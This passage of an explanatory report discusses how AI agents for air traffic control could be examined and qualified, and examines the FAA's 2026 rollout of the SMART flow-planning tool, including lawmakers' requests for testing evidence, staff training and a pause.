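Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade because it was satisfactory in three of four competencies. This is generous, since the fourth was safety and the assessor failed Hawk on it both times. Even a passing grade would not fully qualify a human trainee. Trainees who pass Basic go on to more advanced training, and controllers must then qualify separately for each sector they work in. Licensing therefore does not assume that a person's skill in one sector transfers fully to another. Keane and colleagues propose testing agents on each real sector too.

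Examiners can judge a person from 90 minutes of control because they can take much else for granted. A trainee who separates aircraft well in Medway will almost certainly realise that something is wrong when a pilot reports an impossible position, even if no exercise has included one. Examiners cannot infer the same from a machine's good performance. NATS's flight-plan software had a long record of success before it failed in 2023, but a person who could do the rest of its job would have seen at once that a flight cannot leave the UK before entering it.

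The adapted examination also leaves out many situations that call for common sense. The published list has 39 criteria in scope, three partly in scope and 22 out of scope. Agents do not have to notice when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly, telephone another sector to resolve a conflict or handle an aircraft without a working transponder. They can send several instructions at once, which is impossible on one radio frequency, and researchers can switch off the wind if an agent cannot cope with it. These omissions are reasonable for early research, but an agent's pass would cover less than a trainee's.

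Even when instructors agree about what an agent did in an exercise, they can all be wrong about what it would do elsewhere.

Unlike a human candidate, a single AI agent can take thousands of exercises without tiring or remembering the last one. The digital twin can already generate new traffic, and the project has used language models to turn written descriptions into scenarios. Emergencies such as radio failures, where common sense matters most, still need manual preparation and so take the longest to produce. Instructors could not watch every run, since 1,000 half-hour runs would take 500 hours. They could concentrate on unusual events, runs that the automatic measures flag, and a random sample of the rest.

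AI agents also need more testing than trainees because a provider may use copies of one agent in many sectors. The copies would share every weakness, as NATS's main and backup systems did in 2023. Trainees who pass the same examination have different weaknesses, so a colleague may notice what one of them misses.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms for *Trust & Air Traffic Control*. The controllers relied on a colleague's qualification as a starting point, but worked more formally and cautiously with someone newly qualified until they knew that person's style. Similarly, they learned where each of their tools was unreliable and checked it against other tools. Controllers could come to trust a qualified agent in the same gradual way, although each update might make some of their experience with it out of date.

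A controller would keep practising if the agent recommended instructions, but would practise much less if it controlled the sector under supervision. British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, so a provider that used such an agent would probably have to schedule those hours without it.

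## The FAA's SMART tool in Washington, 2026

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, and on 10 November it extended the tool to the whole country. SMART recommends changes to schedules and routes and leaves separation to controllers. This is a more limited role than that of Project Bluebird's agents, which choose instructions for aircraft but so far only in simulation. Members of Congress still asked the FAA to suspend SMART, mainly because they had seen no evidence of how the agency had tested it or trained its staff.

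### What SMART recommends

SMART looks for when and where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists airline schedules, weather and airport capacity among the tool's inputs. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports about 200 data streams in all, including controller staffing. The FAA writes that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", by which it appears to mean clashes between planned flights, not predicted breaches of the separation minimum.

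If 50 flights are due to cross a sector between 17:00 and 18:00 but its controllers can handle only 40, a tool like this might recommend delaying six departures by 20 minutes and rerouting four other flights. The FAA and the airlines would then agree on the changes, ideally before the aircraft leave the gate.

Officials have given several time scales for SMART. At the launch, the FAA spoke of changes hours or days ahead. The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract in June, mentions days, weeks and even months, and the magazine *Flying* reports a goal of six months. A forecast for the same afternoon depends heavily on the weather, while one for several months ahead can use little more than schedules, seasonal averages and planned closures. An accuracy figure for SMART would therefore mean little without its time scale.

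Air Space Intelligence is building SMART. The company's software already helps airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights. The Air Current reported that the company competed with Palantir and Thales for the work, and that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was leading the programme personally. Lawmakers put the contract at $875 million over 12 years, or about $73 million a year. SMART is an enhancement within Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), the new system for balancing demand and capacity at the FAA's national command centre. The June award covers both, so SMART alone probably costs less than the full amount.

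### Flow and separation

The FAA calls SMART a "planning layer". It does not tell controllers how to keep aircraft apart, and the FAA states that controllers remain responsible for separation. FAA staff must review each recommendation, so SMART would probably be EASA Level 1B, in which software helps with a choice and a person decides and acts.

A network fault grounded flights on 13 November, three days after the national expansion. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy afterwards said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers their traffic near airports and en route. A fault in SMART should therefore be unable to freeze a radar display or to remove a conflict alert as the work at Zurich did in 2002.

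SMART is not safety-critical by the definition that De Petris and colleagues use, but like other planning tools it can affect safety indirectly by overloading a sector. This could happen, for example, if its staffing data were wrong. If a sector can take 40 flights an hour with a full team but only 25 when a controller is off sick, an out-of-date roster would make SMART plan for 15 flights an hour too many. Supervisors would probably notice and restrict the traffic, but some of those flights might already be in the air.

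Duffy's assurance that controllers stay in charge is accurate for separation, but the people who review SMART's recommendations are mainly traffic managers, who plan the flow of traffic through a region. Controllers receive the resulting traffic and can keep the aircraft apart, but they may have no way to tell that a forecast was wrong until the flights arrive.

Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, reports a different account of SMART's authority in *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026). He says controllers had been told that SMART "can adjust schedules and potentially even routes". This may be loose wording for recommendations that a person approves. If SMART did make some changes itself, it would be closer to EASA's Level 2, and staff would need to see what it had done as well as what it proposed.

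### What the FAA has published

The FAA's fact sheet and the department's June announcement describe SMART's purpose, its inputs and its place among other systems. They do not include test results, declared operating limits or a description of how SMART explains a recommendation. Lawmakers asked about most of these subjects in a letter of 9 October, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), and in a second letter in November.

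| Subject | What officials have made public | What lawmakers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Average savings for 180 rerouted flights | Which models SMART uses, how the FAA checked their accuracy, and what data it used |
| Limits | A plan to start with en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above | How SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data |
| Information for staff | A shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity | What training staff had, and how much weight to give a recommendation |
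| Human control | Staff must review recommendations | Whether staff can override one that local managers have accepted, and who records it |
| Fallback | No connection to controllers' main systems | How air traffic control would continue during an outage |

The FAA may have tested SMART without publishing the results. Agencies often keep safety files internal, and Air Space Intelligence's airline customers have used its software on real flights. The FAA could settle the matter by answering the lawmakers' questions. They asked whether the agency completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, the record of hazards its own rules provide for, whether it formally decided that SMART was ready for service, and whether it waived or shortened any review to meet the September date.

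The lawmakers also asked about M-25-21, a White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, which means an agency must test it before use, assess its effects with an independent review and train its operators. The FAA could argue that SMART only plans traffic and so falls outside this category. The lawmakers asked for the written determination that the memorandum requires in that case. The distinction between managing traffic flow and separating aircraft therefore affects the FAA's legal duties as well as SMART's risks. Even a planning tool can need testing and trained users, so the FAA should publish its reason if it decides to exempt SMART.

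SMART's users often have hours to consider its advice, so an explanation could be longer than one for a controller with two converging aircraft. The flow managers in the TAPAS trial mainly wanted to see how a plan would affect each sector. Forecasts of each sector's demand with and without the recommended changes would show this, whereas a display of SMART's 200 inputs would not. Managers could later compare the forecasts with the traffic that arrived.

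Coping with a SMART failure may become harder over time. If SMART failed in autumn 2026, managers could presumably plan as they had a few weeks earlier. But FMDS, the system that contains it, is due to replace decades-old equipment. Once the FAA retires that equipment, managers could no longer return to it, and they would also have had less practice planning without SMART's advice.

### The FAA's AI roadmap

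The FAA's general plan for AI, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train in advance and leave fixed until they release a new version, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Test results for a learned model remain evidence about that model until the next release, although the traffic may change in the meantime. For a learning model, assurance has to continue during operation because the model keeps changing after it is tested.

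EASA also distinguishes models that keep learning in service from those that don't, and Issue 02 of its guidance excludes the ones that keep learning. The FAA's roadmap covers both kinds and treats them as separate problems. The two agencies differ more on explainability. EASA lists objectives for explanations to users and to engineers. The FAA's roadmap has no comparable list for suppliers to satisfy because it is a plan for developing assurance methods.

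It is unclear from the public descriptions of SMART whether its models are fixed or adapt to recent traffic. According to the fact sheet, it "continuously updates forecasts", but a fixed model also produces new forecasts whenever its inputs change. If the models are fixed, the FAA can test each version before release, but if they adapt, good test results from September are weaker evidence of how the system performs in December.

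Duffy has tried to reassure people by stressing how simple the technology is. *FAA soll KI-Pilotprojekt für Fluglotsen in Washington aussetzen* (2026), from the German aviation site airliners.de, reports that he called SMART essentially "dumb AI". *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) describes how he had earlier contrasted such tools with the advanced general-purpose models that have caused wider concern. This is a fair reply to the fear that SMART might behave like an uncontrolled agent, which the lawmakers' letter raises by citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but it does not answer the question about accuracy. A simple forecasting model can be badly wrong about a thunderstorm, although engineers would probably find out why more quickly than with a complex one.

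### The request for a pause

On the day of the launch, Beyer called for SMART to be suspended at least until controllers' feedback and "independently verified stress testing" had shown that it was safe. He had been told that the FAA had not consulted controllers on the tool's design or trained them to use it before it reached their airports. He also objected to using AI as a substitute for hiring more controllers.

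Beyer later had "a good conversation" with Bedford that relieved some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, published on 2 October. He evidently still had others, since Reuters' *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026) names him among the more than two dozen lawmakers whose request for a pause became public on 13 October.

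The trial's location made the lawmakers' request more urgent. An airliner and a military helicopter had collided near Reagan National in January 2025, killing 67 people, and the lawmakers asked why the FAA had chosen that region for the first trial. A planning tool for high-altitude traffic would have had little effect on a collision so close to an airport. Workload is a stronger reason to question the choice of Washington, because staff in a busy and complex region have less time to learn a new system.

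The letter's argument about staff is stronger than its argument about the technology. The lawmakers had heard from several sources that front-line staff learned of SMART only days in advance or not at all. They also cited research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly under heavy workload. If both points are right, requiring staff to review every recommendation protects less than it seems to, because untrained and busy reviewers are the most likely to approve whatever they see. The FAA could test this by recording how often staff reject SMART's advice and whether they reject bad advice more often than good. The lawmakers asked whether the agency keeps such records.

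The letter asks what the FAA discussed with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, before the launch. It also asks what feedback the FAA received and whether it met its duty to notify or bargain with the union. Neither Beyer nor the letter attributes the complaints about training to NATCA, so they are not evidence of the union's position.

In June, the head of the airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, praised the programme in the department's announcement. Beyer and the other lawmakers cite a Politico report of 18 September that airlines were privately "panicking" about the launch, and that industry officials did not think SMART was ready to transform flight operations immediately. An airline can want better planning and still fear that a hurried launch would disrupt its schedule.

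Bedford defends SMART by arguing that better tools lead to better decisions. He told Reuters that it would be "transformational" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). Outside critics mostly doubt its importance or its scale. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports the view that SMART will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

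OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that others wonder whether software made for dispatchers can work for the whole country. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were sceptical at first, and managers had to persuade them that the company's earlier tool was a decision aid that would not "run rogue". That experience supports the claim that staff can learn to work with such software, but it is weaker evidence about SMART's recommendations, because an airline plans only its own flights and mostly takes other traffic as given. A national tool moves many airlines' flights at once, and each reroute adds traffic somewhere else. It also has to share scarce capacity among competitors, so its users will need to see whether a plan is fair as well as efficient.

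### The national expansion

In mid-September, Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI. The lawmakers had understood that the Washington launch on 21 September would begin a 90-day evaluation, ending on 20 December, with national use to follow. The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November, after 50 days. It may have changed the plan or judged the early results good enough.

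On the day of the expansion, the FAA said that 180 flights, fewer than four a day, had taken new routes with SMART's help since September. Each flight saved an average of just under 80 gallons of fuel and 10 minutes, for a total of about 30 hours of flying time. The figures suggest that SMART can find useful shortcuts, but they depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. They also leave out recommendations that staff rejected and congestion that SMART failed to predict.

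The sample is also small. Even if experts had judged each of the 180 reroutes good or bad, and the cases were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

SMART's results in Washington come from late September to early November, when the city has little snow and few of the summer thunderstorms that close large areas of airspace at short notice. They are therefore limited evidence of how the tool would perform there in July, and weaker evidence of how it would perform in Chicago in January. Testing SMART on recorded traffic from other seasons and regions would be a sensible way to fill this gap. The FAA may already have done so, and publishing the results would answer much of the criticism.

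House Democrats had already requested an audit of SMART in October, and the political dispute grew after the expansion. A group of 24, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote on 24 November that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that they also raised possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace. If staff did fear retaliation, the FAA would lose one of its best ways of learning where SMART performs badly, since the people who use it every day are likely to notice first. The lawmakers asked for a reply by 30 November.
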